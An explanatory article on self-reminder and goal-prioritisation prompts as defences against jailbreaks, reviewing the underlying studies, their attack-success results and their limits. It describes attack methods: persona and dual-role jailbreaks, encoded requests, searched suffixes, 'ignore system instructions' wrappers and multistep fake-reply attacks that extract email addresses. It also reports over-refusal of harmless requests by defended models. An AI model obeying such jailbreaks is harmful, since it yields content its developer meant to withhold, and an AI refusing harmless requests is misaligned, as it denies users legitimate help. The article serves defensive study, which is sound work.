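# Self-reminders and goal-prioritisation prompts as defences against jailbreaks

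## What is a jailbreak, and what can a prompt do against it?

A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks for ChatGPT spread on social media soon after OpenAI released it, and in 2023 two groups of researchers proposed defences that consist only of text. A self-reminder adds a sentence about responsible behaviour before and after the user's message. A goal-prioritisation prompt tells the model to rank safety above helpfulness when the two conflict. Neither requires retraining. How well these defences can work depends on how a chat model processes its instructions and on why jailbreaks succeed.

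### How a chat model receives its instructions

A language model takes a sequence of text and produces a likely continuation, one small piece at a time. Chat software joins all the parts of a conversation into a single sequence before the model processes any of it. That sequence can include a system prompt, which is text that the developer places before or around the user's message and that the user normally does not see. The system prompt may set a tone or restrict the topic, or it may tell the model only that it is a helpful assistant, as OpenAI's suggested system prompt did in early 2023. Special markers show where the system prompt ends, where the user's message begins and where the reply should start. *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses* (2024) reproduces the format for Meta's Llama chat models, which places the system prompt inside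 the user's first turn, between markers of its own.

A developer's rule and a user's request both reach the model as words in a sequence. Nothing in the format forces the model to follow one over the other. The model gives the system prompt priority only to the extent that it learned to in training.

Pretraining on a huge body of text gives the model its knowledge and fluency, and further training teaches it to follow instructions. Safety training is fine-tuning (more training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Usually, people or another model compare candidate answers, and the training shifts the model towards the preferred ones. This works well against plain requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) sent 32 undisguised harmful requests, drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's test material, to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's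 Claude v1.3. GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to one, and Claude v1.3 to none.

### What counts as a jailbreak

Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attack as submitting a modified prompt P′ to get an answer to a prompt P that the model would refuse. The attack succeeds if the model's reply to P′ is an on-topic answer to P. In their setting, the attacker can only send chat messages and cannot see the model's internals, edit the system prompt or rewrite earlier turns. Research on adversarial inputs long predates chatbots, but it mostly concerned inputs that cause errors, such as pictures that a model misclassifies. A jailbroken model does something it was already able to do, often competently, and need not be making that sort of error.

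Prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking. It uses instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page, to divert the model from its user's task. In a survey of attacks on AI agents, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) count an injection as a jailbreak only when it also gets past an explicit safety policy.

Many jailbreaks are templates that an attacker can reuse with almost any request, and they fall into a few families. Role-play attacks ask the model to speak as a character to whom the rules do not apply, or as two characters, only one of whom follows the rules. Others claim that the model is running in a developer mode or some other unrestricted state. Reformatting attacks wrap the request in an innocent-looking task, or restrict the form of the answer so that an ordinary refusal doesn't fit.

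Some attacks use a program to search for a suffix, a string of text appended to the request. The search uses an open model's gradients, which measure how small changes in the input would shift the output. The suffix is often gibberish to a human reader, but it can work even on models whose internals the attacker has never seen. Encoding attacks write the request in a cipher or other notation that the model can decode. Multi-turn attacks begin with something harmless and escalate over several messages, building on the model's earlier replies. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024, since extended to 2026) adds a newer kind of attacker, a reasoning model that converses with the target and works out its own approach.

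Test sets sample these families very unevenly, which affects every result measured on them. *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2023) used 58 jailbreak prompts from a public website where users shared what had worked. Of these, 57 give the model a persona exempt from the usual rules, so results on that set are mainly about role-play. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used 50 prompts that cover a wider range of attacks. Role-play or claimed privileges account for 21 of them, machine-made variations of handwritten attacks for ten, reformatting for eight, searched text for four, encoded or altered text for four, and combinations for three. That set has no category for multi-turn attacks.

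### The conflict between being helpful and being safe

A model that refuses a plain request may comply with a disguised one. Most of this literature starts from Wei and colleagues' explanation, which traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train models.

Some jailbreaks exploit what researchers call competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. These goals agree on most inputs, but an attacker can write one on which they conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing an implausible continuation. For example, a user might ask the model to open its reply with an eager phrase. The model complies because the phrase is innocuous and safety training discourages refusing innocuous instructions. But in its pretraining text, a refusal hardly ever follows an eager opening, so the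 most likely continuation is now the harmful answer.

Wei and colleagues tested this by changing one element at a time. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to seven of the 32 requests when told to begin with an eager opening, and to two when told to begin with a neutral greeting. It gave harmful answers to eight when a list of rules forbade the usual words of refusal, and to none when those rules were reversed. The counts are small, but the direction of both differences is consistent with the explanation.

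The other weakness, mismatched generalisation, arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model therefore learns to handle some kinds of text in which it has had little or no practice refusing requests. Encoded text is the clearest example. When Wei and colleagues put their requests into Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to about a third of them. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was less vulnerable because it could not follow the encoding, and the researchers could not classify most of its replies.

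Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models alone would not fix either weakness. Their argument about competing objectives rests on what safety training optimises. The training objective for InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, combined a reward for preferred answers, a penalty for drifting from the pretrained model and a term for predicting pretraining text well. Even the training meant to instil safe behaviour therefore balanced it against other goals, and an attacker needs only an input on which those goals outweigh safety.

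This explanation remains a hypothesis. The experiments show that particular wording matters, but Wei and colleagues could confirm their explanation only indirectly because they had no access to the models' internals or training data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the reasons for these failures as not well enough understood. Researchers continue to use the explanation anyway. For example, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) bases its attacks on the idea of mismatched generalisation.

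A prompt might help resolve the conflict between helpfulness and safety that some jailbreaks exploit. Zhang and colleagues reason that ordinary training never tells a model explicitly which goal takes precedence, so a prompt could do so. Xie and colleagues observe that jailbreaks exploit a model's readiness to follow instructions, and propose using that readiness for defence. It is less clear how a system prompt could help when the model fails to recognise a request as harmful.

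### Who needs a defence made only of text

A company may build a homework helper or a customer-service assistant on someone else's model, sending and receiving text through an application programming interface (API). It cannot inspect the model's parameters or retrain them to make the model refuse requests of the company's choosing. Even when the parameters are public, good safety training takes data, computing power and expertise that a small team may lack. The developer does have full control over the text around the user's message.

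Both 2023 proposals can be used by people who cannot retrain the model. Xie and colleagues stress that their method treats the model as a black box and works through an API. Zhang and colleagues offer their prompt for cases in which training is impossible or too expensive, and a separate training method for other cases. Peng and colleagues describe prompt-level defences as light wrappers that leave the model unchanged. This makes them easy to add or remove, but attacks that tamper with the model itself can bypass them.

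The model a developer rents already has whatever safety training its maker gave it, so the benefit of a safety prompt is only the improvement over the same model without the prompt. That baseline has changed since 2023. According to Mia and colleagues, recent models often resist straightforward harmful requests better than their predecessors did, but automated attacks still get through.

### How researchers score a defence

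The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as having produced a harmful answer:

ASR = successful attacks ÷ total attempts

A lower attack success rate (ASR) is better for the defender. Xie and colleagues combined 58 jailbreak prompts with ten harmful requests, making 580 attempts. When ChatGPT was given a self-reminder, roughly 112 of these produced a harmful answer, an ASR of 112 ÷ 580, or about 19%. Without the reminder, about 390 did, an ASR of about 67%. The ASR therefore fell by about 48 percentage points, which means about 70% fewer successful attacks.

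A defended ASR is only informative alongside the undefended one. An ASR of 5% is a good result if the undefended model scores 67%, but it shows no improvement if that model already scores 5%. Xie and colleagues kept only prompts that had succeeded against undefended ChatGPT more than 20% of the time, so their 67% describes attacks already known to work, not jailbreak attempts in general. Their 580 attempts are also not independent pieces of evidence, because a wrapper that defeats the defence on one request is likely to defeat it on others.

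A low success rate per attempt can also mislead, since an attacker may try again. If each attempt had an independent 19% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 88% of the time, or about 40% of the time if the chance were 5%. Real attempts are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but an attacker who needs a single harmful answer still has a much better chance of getting it than the ASR.

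The results depend on the judge, the person, rule or model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. Wei and colleagues labelled thousands of answers by hand and used a third category, "unclear", for replies that neither refused nor addressed the request. Zhang and colleagues used a small trained classifier with a reported accuracy of about 96%. Xie, Yi and colleagues describe a mixed procedure in their *Supplementary Information for "Defending ChatGPT against Jailbreak Attack via Self-Reminder"*. One automatic check looked for a marker word that the harmful request required in the answer, another used ChatGPT to classify the answer, and a person decided the cases where the two checks disagreed. The checks agreed about nine times in ten, and when they agreed they were right more than 98% of the time.

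Even a careful method of judging attacks can change the results. On a sample of attacks, adding the marker word raised the attack success rate (ASR) without the defence from about 66% to 69%, and lowered the ASR with it from 22% to just under 20%. Xie and colleagues considered the effect insignificant, and it is small, but both shifts make the defence look more effective. A deeper limitation, which Peng and colleagues point out, is that ASR does not separate getting past a refusal from obtaining accurate and dangerous information, so a confident but useless answer counts as a success for the attacker.

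Attacks can also be fixed or adaptive. A fixed attack is written without regard to the defence it is tested on, like the prompts Xie and colleagues took from the website, so it shows how the defence copes with jailbreaks already in circulation. An adaptive attack is one that a person designs, or a program searches for, against the particular defence in place, so it shows how the defence might fare once attackers know about it. Wei and colleagues use the term "adaptive attack" more loosely. Their attack counts as successful if any one of 28 ready-made jailbreaks works on a given request, and by that standard GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 both failed on all 32 requests. This models a persistent attacker, but none of the 28 jailbreaks was aimed at an added safety prompt.

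Finally, a defence needs a test on harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. Researchers measure it as the share of harmless requests that the defended model refuses, or the share that it answers properly. Zhang and colleagues compared the quality of answers to 180 everyday queries, and Xie and colleagues ran standard language tasks such as summarising and translating. Both tests show whether a safety prompt makes a model worse at ordinary work, but few of these tasks resemble harmful requests closely enough to trigger a mistaken refusal. Such tests can miss over-refusal like that of Claude v1.3, which refused every harmful request that Wei and colleagues put to it in a role-play wrapper, a perfect score by ASR, but also refused their harmless control request.

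## How does a self-reminder work, and what did its first tests show?

Xie and colleagues introduced the self-reminder in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in December 2023. It has two parts, totalling 39 words. The first part, placed before the user's message, begins "You should be a responsible ChatGPT and should not generate harmful or misleading content!" and then asks for a responsible answer to the query. The second, a single sentence after the message, repeats the instruction, starting with "Remember". The developer's software adds both parts to every message, suspicious or not.

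The wrapper tells the model to be a responsible ChatGPT, but it does not define harmful content, give examples or mention refusing. Its wording has outlasted the models of its time. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) uses it unchanged as a baseline defence for diffusion language models, so these models are also told to be a responsible ChatGPT, although they generate text by a different process from ChatGPT's.

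### The reasoning behind the wrapper

In psychology, a self-reminder is a cue, such as a note or a rehearsed phrase, that helps a person remember a task or resist an impulse. Xie and colleagues noted that language models show some human-like reasoning, and thought a similar cue might steer a model's behaviour. They also pointed to studies in which models had checked and corrected their own answers. The analogy with people is loose, because the developer writes the reminder and the model processes it like any other text, but the test results do not depend on the analogy being right.

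Xie and colleagues also reasoned from jailbreaks themselves. Many jailbreaks put ChatGPT into an unrestricted mode, so they inferred that a developer could set a mode in the same way. The developer also controls the outermost text, so any mode the user describes sits inside the developer's. They therefore call their method a "system-mode" self-reminder.

The main example is a request for a blackmail letter. ChatGPT refused the plain request but wrote the letter when the prompt also told it to adopt a persona free of all restrictions. It refused again when the self-reminder surrounded that whole prompt.

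Xie and colleagues give a more revealing example in their supplement. The jailbreak sets up a character called Eva and a routine of printing "REJECTED" if a command cannot be carried out, then printing "ALLOWED" and complying anyway. Without the reminder, ChatGPT printed "ALLOWED" and wrote a false news story about Bill Gates and vaccines. With the reminder, it still printed the jailbreak's "REJECTED", but then cited the principles of responsible AI and stopped. Because this is one chosen example, it doesn't show how often the reminder has this effect.

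### The jailbreaks and the harmful requests

The jailbreaks came from a website called Jailbreak Chat. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, reports that Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, created the site. Albert gathered prompts from Reddit and other forums and added some of his own. Visitors could submit jailbreaks and vote on how well they worked. The collection therefore reflects what hobbyists had found effective by early 2023, mostly against ChatGPT.

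The site held 76 prompts when Xie and colleagues used it. They left out two that needed editing by hand for each task, and 58 of the other 74 passed the 20% success threshold against undefended ChatGPT.

They also looked at which prompt features went with success. Longer prompts generally did better, perhaps because they have room for more detailed instructions and persuasion. ASR was also higher for the 16 prompts that added a fictional scenario to the usual persona, and for the 28 that forbade ethical comments or warnings in the answer. Five prompts instead demanded a disclaimer and were very successful. Xie and colleagues suggest that this demand tricks the model into producing something that would need a disclaimer. A threatening or commanding tone, which 26 prompts used, made little or no difference.

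Five of the ten harmful requests were for misinformation: the benefits of eating glass, a denial of global warming, a rumour about the basketball player Stephen Curry, a claim that Citibank would soon go bankrupt, and fake news about China. The other five, which Xie and colleagues labelled "toxic", were for a phishing email, a blackmail letter, a pornographic story, an advertisement for illegal drugs and a script for attacking a database. The researchers ran all 580 combinations five times with the reminder and five times without it, which gave 2,900 answers per model in each condition.

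### How far the reminder cut attack success

Xie and colleagues tested 2023 versions of four models. ChatGPT ran on the March version of GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 was the June version. Llama-2 was Meta's 13-billion-parameter chat model. Vicuna, also with 13 billion parameters, is an open model fine-tuned from the original Llama without an emphasis on safety. The table gives the average ASR without and then with the reminder. The last two columns average the five requests in each category.

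| Model | All requests | Misinformation | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.21% → 19.34% | 80.3% → 24.5% | 54.1% → 14.2% |
| GPT-4 | 20.00% → 4.65% | 37.9% → 9.3% | 2.1% → 0.0% |
| Llama-2 | 14.17% → 4.97% | 22.0% → 8.1% | 6.3% → 1.9% |
| Vicuna | 86.69% → 69.62% | 87.9% → 73.0% | 85.4% → 66.3% |

The reminder prevented about 71% of the attacks that had succeeded against ChatGPT, 77% of those against GPT-4 and 65% of those against Llama-2. It prevented only 20% of those against Vicuna. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower figure to Vicuna's lack of safety training, which left little trained behaviour for a reminder to reinforce.

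Without the reminder, GPT-4 and Llama-2 had a much lower ASR than ChatGPT. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the greater emphasis on safety in the two models' training. The choice of attacks may also have contributed, because the researchers kept only jailbreaks that worked on ChatGPT. Jailbreaks chosen because they worked on GPT-4 would have given it a higher initial ASR, and the reminder might have been more or less effective against them.

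For ChatGPT, the paper reports a P value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the reminder had no effect) of about three in ten trillion. The test compares five runs without the reminder to five with it, all on the same 580 combinations. It rules out random variation in the model's answers as the cause of the fall, but it cannot show that the fall would be as large for other jailbreaks or requests.

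### Why misinformation got through more often

With the reminder in place, no toxic request succeeded against GPT-4 in any of the five runs, and the attacks that still worked all produced misinformation. The other three models also complied more often with requests for misinformation than with toxic requests.

Xie and colleagues offer two explanations. Developers may have worked harder on refusals of overtly harmful requests when they first trained the models. Such requests also tend to contain words that reveal their purpose, such as "blackmail". A request for a news story has no such signal, and the harm depends on whether the story is true. The wrapper does tell the model to avoid misleading content, which covers these cases, so the difficulty seems to lie in recognising them.

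On ChatGPT, however, misinformation requests had a higher ASR with the reminder mainly because their ASR was higher without it. The reminder reduced the ASR by similar proportions, about 70% for misinformation and 74% for toxic requests. Success rates in the two categories also overlap. The phishing email, a toxic request, and the fake news about China both succeeded 73% of the time without the reminder, and 22% and 18% of the time with it. A phishing email is meant to look like ordinary correspondence, which may be why its success rates were closer to those of the misinformation requests. Each category has only five requests, so one unusual request can noticeably shift the average.

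Some jailbreaks were also more resistant to the reminder. These tended to give very detailed instructions for a specific goal, such as a particular kind of misinformation. Other resistant jailbreaks forbade the responses that a successful defence would produce, for example by telling the model not to warn the user or mention being a responsible AI. They were not written with the self-reminder in mind, but some of their instructions directly contradicted it.

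### Position, tone and wording

Xie and colleagues ran several smaller experiments on ChatGPT to find out which parts of the wrapper mattered. They plotted the results without printing averages, so the order of the variants is clearer than the size of the differences.

One experiment compared the full wrapper with the opening alone and the closing alone. The full wrapper worked best, followed by the opening alone. Xie and colleagues conclude that surrounding the message matters because it sets a context for everything inside. They suggest that the opening works better than the closing because prompts in the training data often assign the model a role at the start.

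Repetition could also explain some of the full wrapper's advantage, because removing one part means the model receives the instruction once instead of twice. Putting both sentences before the user's message would separate the effect of repetition from that of position, but Xie and colleagues do not report this test.

In another experiment, Xie and colleagues varied the reminder's tone, drawing on research into how teachers address students. One version warned the model and another praised it. Both protected ChatGPT, as did the original, and the praising version did slightly better. This small difference comes from ten harmful requests on one model, so it is weak evidence for praising models in general.

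The researchers also explained jailbreaks and self-reminders to ChatGPT and asked it to write five reminders, each a pair of sentences to go before and after a user's message. One pair instructs the model to consider the consequences of its answer, then to check that the answer does not encourage harm. All five pairs lowered the ASR, so the effect does not depend on the exact wording of the handwritten version.

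Xie and colleagues then used these five pairs and the handwritten reminder as starting points for an automatic search, which they adapted from *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023). In each round, that method generates many new candidates from the current prompts and keeps the best few. The "gradient" in the title is a written criticism of the prompt, which guides the next revision much as a numerical gradient guides ordinary training.

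In the version for self-reminders, the program began each round by measuring the ASR on a separate training set of 370 attacks, made from 37 further jailbreaks and ten further requests. It then picked five attacks that had got past the current reminder and prompted a model for five reasons why the reminder had failed. The prompt listed possible reasons, such as an unclear boundary between the reminder and the user's text, or a tone that needed changing. GPT-4 then rewrote the reminder using the model's answers. The process ran for up to ten rounds from each starting point and stopped early if the ASR on the training set fell below 5%.

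Xie and colleagues report a substantial fall in attack success rate (ASR) with the winning reminder, which they also tested on the original 580 attacks. Its opening resembles the handwritten one but adds references to ethical guidelines and offensive content. The closing differs more because it explicitly tells the model to refuse requests involving harmful or misleading content, whereas the handwritten version asks only for a responsible answer, without defining "responsible".

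However, the search scored each reminder only by how many attacks got through, with no penalty for refusing harmless requests. It could therefore have selected a reminder that made ChatGPT refuse too much.

### Two attacks aimed at the reminder

All 58 jailbreaks were fixed attacks, so Xie and colleagues also wrote two adaptive ones. Both wrapped the jailbreak in another layer of text that told ChatGPT to ignore any system instructions outside that layer. This is a natural way to attack the defence if it works by setting the outermost mode.

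The researchers describe the reminder as generally robust to both attacks. They found that one attack succeeded more often than the other, although the two had the same aim and differed only in wording. They left this difference for future research.

Two handwritten attacks are a very weak test. Both use the same idea, and Xie and colleagues tried them on only one model. They do not report revising the attacks after seeing which ones failed, which a determined attacker would do. The two attacks also had different results, which suggests that other wordings might do better still. If one wording in five could defeat the reminder, two wordings chosen at random would both fail 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). The test shows that one obvious countermeasure does not reliably defeat the reminder, but it gives little evidence about what a systematic search would find, and later researchers have built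 much stronger attacks.

### Extracting email addresses

The clearest failure in the original tests involved a different kind of harm, the disclosure of private information. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT*, had tried to make ChatGPT reveal personal details that it might have memorised in training. They could not inspect the training data, so they used the Enron emails, a public collection of about half a million messages from some 150 employees of the American energy company. ChatGPT had probably been trained on these emails, because several widely used websites host them.

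Li and colleagues compared three ways of getting email addresses from a model. A direct request gives a person's name and asks for the address. A single-step jailbreak sends a jailbreak prompt and then makes the request. The multistep version supplies a short conversation in which the model appears to have accepted the jailbreak. On 88 addresses ending in "@enron.com", the direct request recovered none, the single-step jailbreak 26 and the multistep version 37.

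Xie and colleagues repeated the test with 100 addresses at Enron, which they called frequent, and 100 from elsewhere, which they called infrequent. In all three approaches they also invited the model to guess, so they reported both how often ChatGPT gave any address, which they counted as the ASR, and how often the address was right. The table shows each figure without and then with the reminder.

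| Approach | Frequent: address given | Frequent: address correct | Infrequent: address given | Infrequent: address correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.40% → 0.20% | 0.20% → 0.20% | 0.60% → 0.20% | 0.40% → 0.00% |
| Single-step jailbreak | 62.60% → 21.00% | 37.00% → 9.60% | 49.40% → 11.60% | 8.60% → 2.00% |
| Multistep jailbreak | 93.20% → 80.00% | 56.00% → 46.40% | 88.60% → 78.60% | 16.00% → 14.60% |

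The reminder worked about as well against the single-step jailbreak as it had in the main test. It cut the ASR on frequent addresses by about two thirds and the number of correct addresses by almost three quarters. But against the multistep version it cut the ASR by only about a seventh, and ChatGPT still gave the right address for 46 of every 100 people at Enron. Direct requests almost never worked even without the reminder, so it had almost nothing to prevent, although Xie and colleagues claim a pronounced benefit there too.

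The two columns of correct addresses also show how much ASR can overstate the harm. Without the reminder, the multistep jailbreak got an address for 89% of the infrequent cases, but only 16% were right. Accuracy was much higher for Enron, perhaps partly because those addresses all share the same ending, which leaves less to guess.

Xie and colleagues think the multistep attack succeeds because the conversation already contains a false reply, in ChatGPT's name, that accepts the new role. This may weaken the reminder. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by removing only the reply. The attack also depends on how much of the conversation the attacker controls. Li and colleagues worked through an API, which lets the caller supply the earlier turns. A chat service that keeps its own record of each conversation would make a false reply harder to insert, although a user could still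 write one into an ordinary message.

### The limits that Xie and colleagues acknowledged

Xie and colleagues say they do not know how the reminder changes the model's processing. Their evidence covers only inputs and outputs, and they leave that question to further research. ChatGPT scored about the same with and without the reminder on a few standard language tasks, but they concede that these tasks cannot represent everything users ask. In their examples, the reminder led ChatGPT to add uninformative statements about its responsibilities as an AI.

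The researchers expected their set of jailbreaks to need updating as models changed, and some of the models they tested are now being retired. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* set January 27, 2025 as the retirement date for the version of GPT-3.5 used for all the ChatGPT results. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* schedules the shutdown of the GPT-4 version for October 23, 2026. After that, outside researchers will be able to repeat the original experiment only on Llama-2 and Vicuna, whose parameters are public.

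## What does ranking safety above helpfulness add?

A self-reminder stresses safety but does not specify what the model should do when following the user's instructions would be unsafe. Zhang and colleagues, a group led from Tsinghua University, raised this objection in a paper first circulated in November 2023 and published in revised form at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They argue that the self-reminder does too little to resolve the conflict between helpfulness and safety, so their own prompt tells the model to prioritise safety.

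In one of their examples, the jailbreak tells ChatGPT to answer every question twice, first normally and then as NRAF ("No Restrictions and Filters"), a character who never refuses. The user asks how to break someone out of jail. With the self-reminder in place, ChatGPT declined in its normal voice and then began to list methods as NRAF, so it both gave a responsible answer and obeyed the user. With the goal-prioritisation prompt, it refused outright.

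The objection is open to dispute, because the self-reminder instructs the model not to generate harmful content and allows no exceptions. Read literally, it already puts safety first. The goal-prioritisation prompt states explicitly that helpfulness must give way to safety. Experiments are needed to show whether that explicit statement changes a model's behaviour.

### What the prompt contains

The goal-prioritisation prompt is roughly 500 words long, compared with 39 for the self-reminder. It opens by telling the model to "always prioritize safety goal over helpfulness goal". The next sentences explain that the model should refuse if an answer could be unsafe or harmful, and otherwise help as thoroughly as possible.

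Two in-context examples follow, each with a sample request and reply. In the harmless one, a user asks how to get good grades. The reply begins with a section labelled "Internal thoughts", which says that the query is safe and that answering it would not violate the priority requirement. A section labelled "Final response" then gives ten study tips, which take up more than half of the prompt.

The harmful example is itself a small jailbreak. The user asks, as an expert, how to handle a bomb threat, then tells the model to ignore that question and explain how to make a bomb. The example then gives sample thoughts that identify the harm and put safety first, followed by a one-sentence refusal.

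The prompt then introduces the real task and instructs the model to write its thoughts, including how the priority rule applies, before its final response, and to refuse if there is a safety concern. The user's message comes next, followed only by a heading for the reply.

Suppose a programmer asks how to kill a Python process, a harmless request that contains a violent word. The developer's software inserts the question at the end of the template and sends everything to the model. Following the examples, the model first writes its internal thoughts. If it reasons well, it concludes that the question is about stopping a computer program and that answering it is consistent with the rule. With that conclusion already in the text, the model then writes its final response, giving the command that ends the process. The software can remove the thoughts and show the programmer only the answer.

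If the analysis focused on the word "kill" instead, the same steps would lead to a refusal. The prompt did increase refusals of such requests on most of the models Zhang and colleagues tested.

Meta's Llama-2 chat models seemed to have difficulty with this template, so the researchers wrote a second version for them. This version repeats the rule, puts the harmful example first and adds instructions after the user's message. It also includes a warning against being too conservative.

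### The comparison with self-reminders

For their main test, Zhang and colleagues combined 50 jailbreak prompts with 20 harmful questions, which gave 1,000 attempts for each model and defence. The questions included how to ruin someone's self-confidence and how to get people to buy fake money. They were the 20 that had succeeded most often in *GPTFUZZER* (2023), a paper on generating jailbreaks automatically. As in Xie and colleagues' test, the attacks were therefore harder to resist than a typical sample.

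The self-reminder was almost identical to the original, with "responsible assistant" in place of "responsible ChatGPT". The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) for each condition.

| Model | No defence | Self-reminder | Goal prioritisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (June 2023) | 66.4% | 28.1% | 3.6% |
| ChatGPT (January 2024) | 52.1% | 20.2% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 48.3% | 7.2% | 3.1% |
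| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 11.9% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 57.8% | 43.7% | 35.0% |
| Vicuna-33B | 68.2% | 56.3% | 19.2% |

On the June 2023 version of ChatGPT, 281 of the 1,000 attempts got past the self-reminder and 36 got past the goal-prioritisation prompt. The difference on GPT-4 was much smaller, 72 attempts against 31, because the self-reminder already stopped most of the attacks. By January 2024, OpenAI had made both models harder to jailbreak without any added prompt. The defences were then less than two percentage points apart on GPT-4 but still almost 17 points apart on ChatGPT.

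These results give little sign that the self-reminder was tested in a weak form, although researchers who propose a defence have an incentive to test its rival that way. The self-reminder prevented 58% of the successful attacks on ChatGPT here, compared with 71% in Xie and colleagues' own experiment. On Vicuna-13B, it prevented a fifth of them in both experiments. The two experiments used different sets of jailbreaks, so exact agreement would be surprising.

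The breakdown by type of attack fits the objection to self-reminders. On ChatGPT, the self-reminder was least effective against jailbreaks that assign several roles, like the NRAF prompt. These succeeded 87.1% of the time without a defence and 65.7% with the self-reminder. The success rate of single-role jailbreaks fell much further, from 93.8% to 37.5%. In the paper's November 2023 version, goal prioritisation kept the success rate of both kinds below 2%. That version gave an overall average of 2.0% for ChatGPT, rather than the 3.6% published later, so its detailed figures are approximate.

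The judge was *GPTFUZZER*'s classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on 7,700 ChatGPT answers to jailbreaks. In *GPTFUZZER*'s own evaluation, it detected 94.1% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 2.7% of harmless ones. It was well suited to these questions because they came from the same collection, but it was trained only on answers from ChatGPT, not Vicuna.

At that false-alarm rate, the classifier would report an ASR of 2.7% even if every answer were harmless. The true error may be smaller, because plain refusals are probably easier to recognise than other harmless answers. Still, the difference between 3.1% and 3.6% is too small to interpret. Errors of this size could not account for the difference between 28.1% and 3.6%.

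### A wider range of harmful questions

The main test mostly concerned illegal activity, so Zhang and colleagues ran a second one based on Wild Jailbreak, a dataset from other researchers. It covered nine kinds of harm, including hate speech, malware, fraud and privacy violations. They dropped questions that ChatGPT would answer without a jailbreak, as well as disputed categories such as legal opinion, and kept only jailbreaks with a high success rate.

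Attacks on ChatGPT succeeded 46.0% of the time without a defence, 31.3% with the self-reminder and 2.2% with goal prioritisation. The gap between the two defences was even wider than in the main test. For GPT-4 the three rates were 3.0%, 2.6% and 1.4%, so there were few successful attacks for either prompt to prevent.

The two defences performed almost equally on the two smallest models. Vicuna-7B scored 45.2% with the self-reminder and 42.9% with goal prioritisation, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model scored 7.2% and 7.0%. The review *SoK* (2026) also found the two defences nearly equal on a Llama model of about that size. In this test, goal prioritisation had its large advantage on ChatGPT and the bigger Vicuna models.

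The second test used a different scoring rule, which counted every answer without an explicit refusal as harmful. This may favour goal prioritisation, because its harmful example includes a standard refusal that the model can copy. A self-reminder asks only for a responsible answer, so a model might write something harmless without refusing. In the main test, for example, a jailbreak asked how to get people to buy fake money, and ChatGPT with the self-reminder wrote about selling "novelty currency". The second test's rule would count such a reply as a successful attack, even if it was no use to a counterfeiter.

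### What happens without the examples or the analysis

Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the prompt mattered by removing the two examples in one experiment and the written analysis in another. The table compares the results on ChatGPT with those for the complete prompt and the self-reminder.

| Prompt | Ranking rule | Examples | Written analysis | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | No | No | No | 66.4% |
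| Self-reminder | No | No | No | 28.1% |
| Goal prioritisation without examples | Yes | No | Yes | 10.8% |
| Goal prioritisation without analysis | Yes | Yes | No | 10.5% |
| Complete goal prioritisation | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3.6% |

Removing either part roughly tripled the ASR, though both shortened prompts still did much better than the self-reminder. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the examples help the model understand what the rule requires, and that the analysis acts as a buffer because the model examines a complicated request before answering.

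The detailed results partly support this. Without the analysis, single-role jailbreaks succeeded 25.0% of the time, suffixes found by automatic search succeeded 1.2% of the time, and encoded or altered requests never succeeded. Role-play prompts often contain long stories and many instructions, so there is more hidden meaning for an analysis to uncover than in a short request with gibberish attached.

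The second experiment removed the analysis from the prompt. It also replaced the bomb example with one about a denial-of-service attack, which floods a server with traffic, and shortened the sample answer about grades. These other changes may have had little effect, but the rise from 3.6% to 10.5% may not be due entirely to removing the analysis.

Examples do not help every safety prompt. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added three sample refusals to a role instruction, which described the model as a safe assistant, and to a task instruction, which said that its task was to give safe answers. When Alibaba's Qwen-7B-Chat received jailbroken requests, the refusals raised its share of safe answers from 94.6% to 99.1% under the role instruction but lowered it from 96.5% to 82.9% under the task instruction.

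Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role instructions and weaken task instructions, but the benefit is less certain than the harm. Even with the role instruction, the sample refusals reduced safety by an average of 0.9 percentage points across the four test sets, with wide variation between cases. The effect of examples on ChatGPT in 2023 is therefore a poor guide to their effect on another model or with another instruction.

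### Does the exact wording matter?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the long handwritten prompt's success depended on its exact wording by making six variants. Two changed the harmless example, two changed the harmful example, and two used instructions that ChatGPT had rephrased. Across the original and the six variants, the average ASR was 4.5% for ChatGPT, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread) of 1.8 points, and 22.5% for Vicuna-13B, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points.

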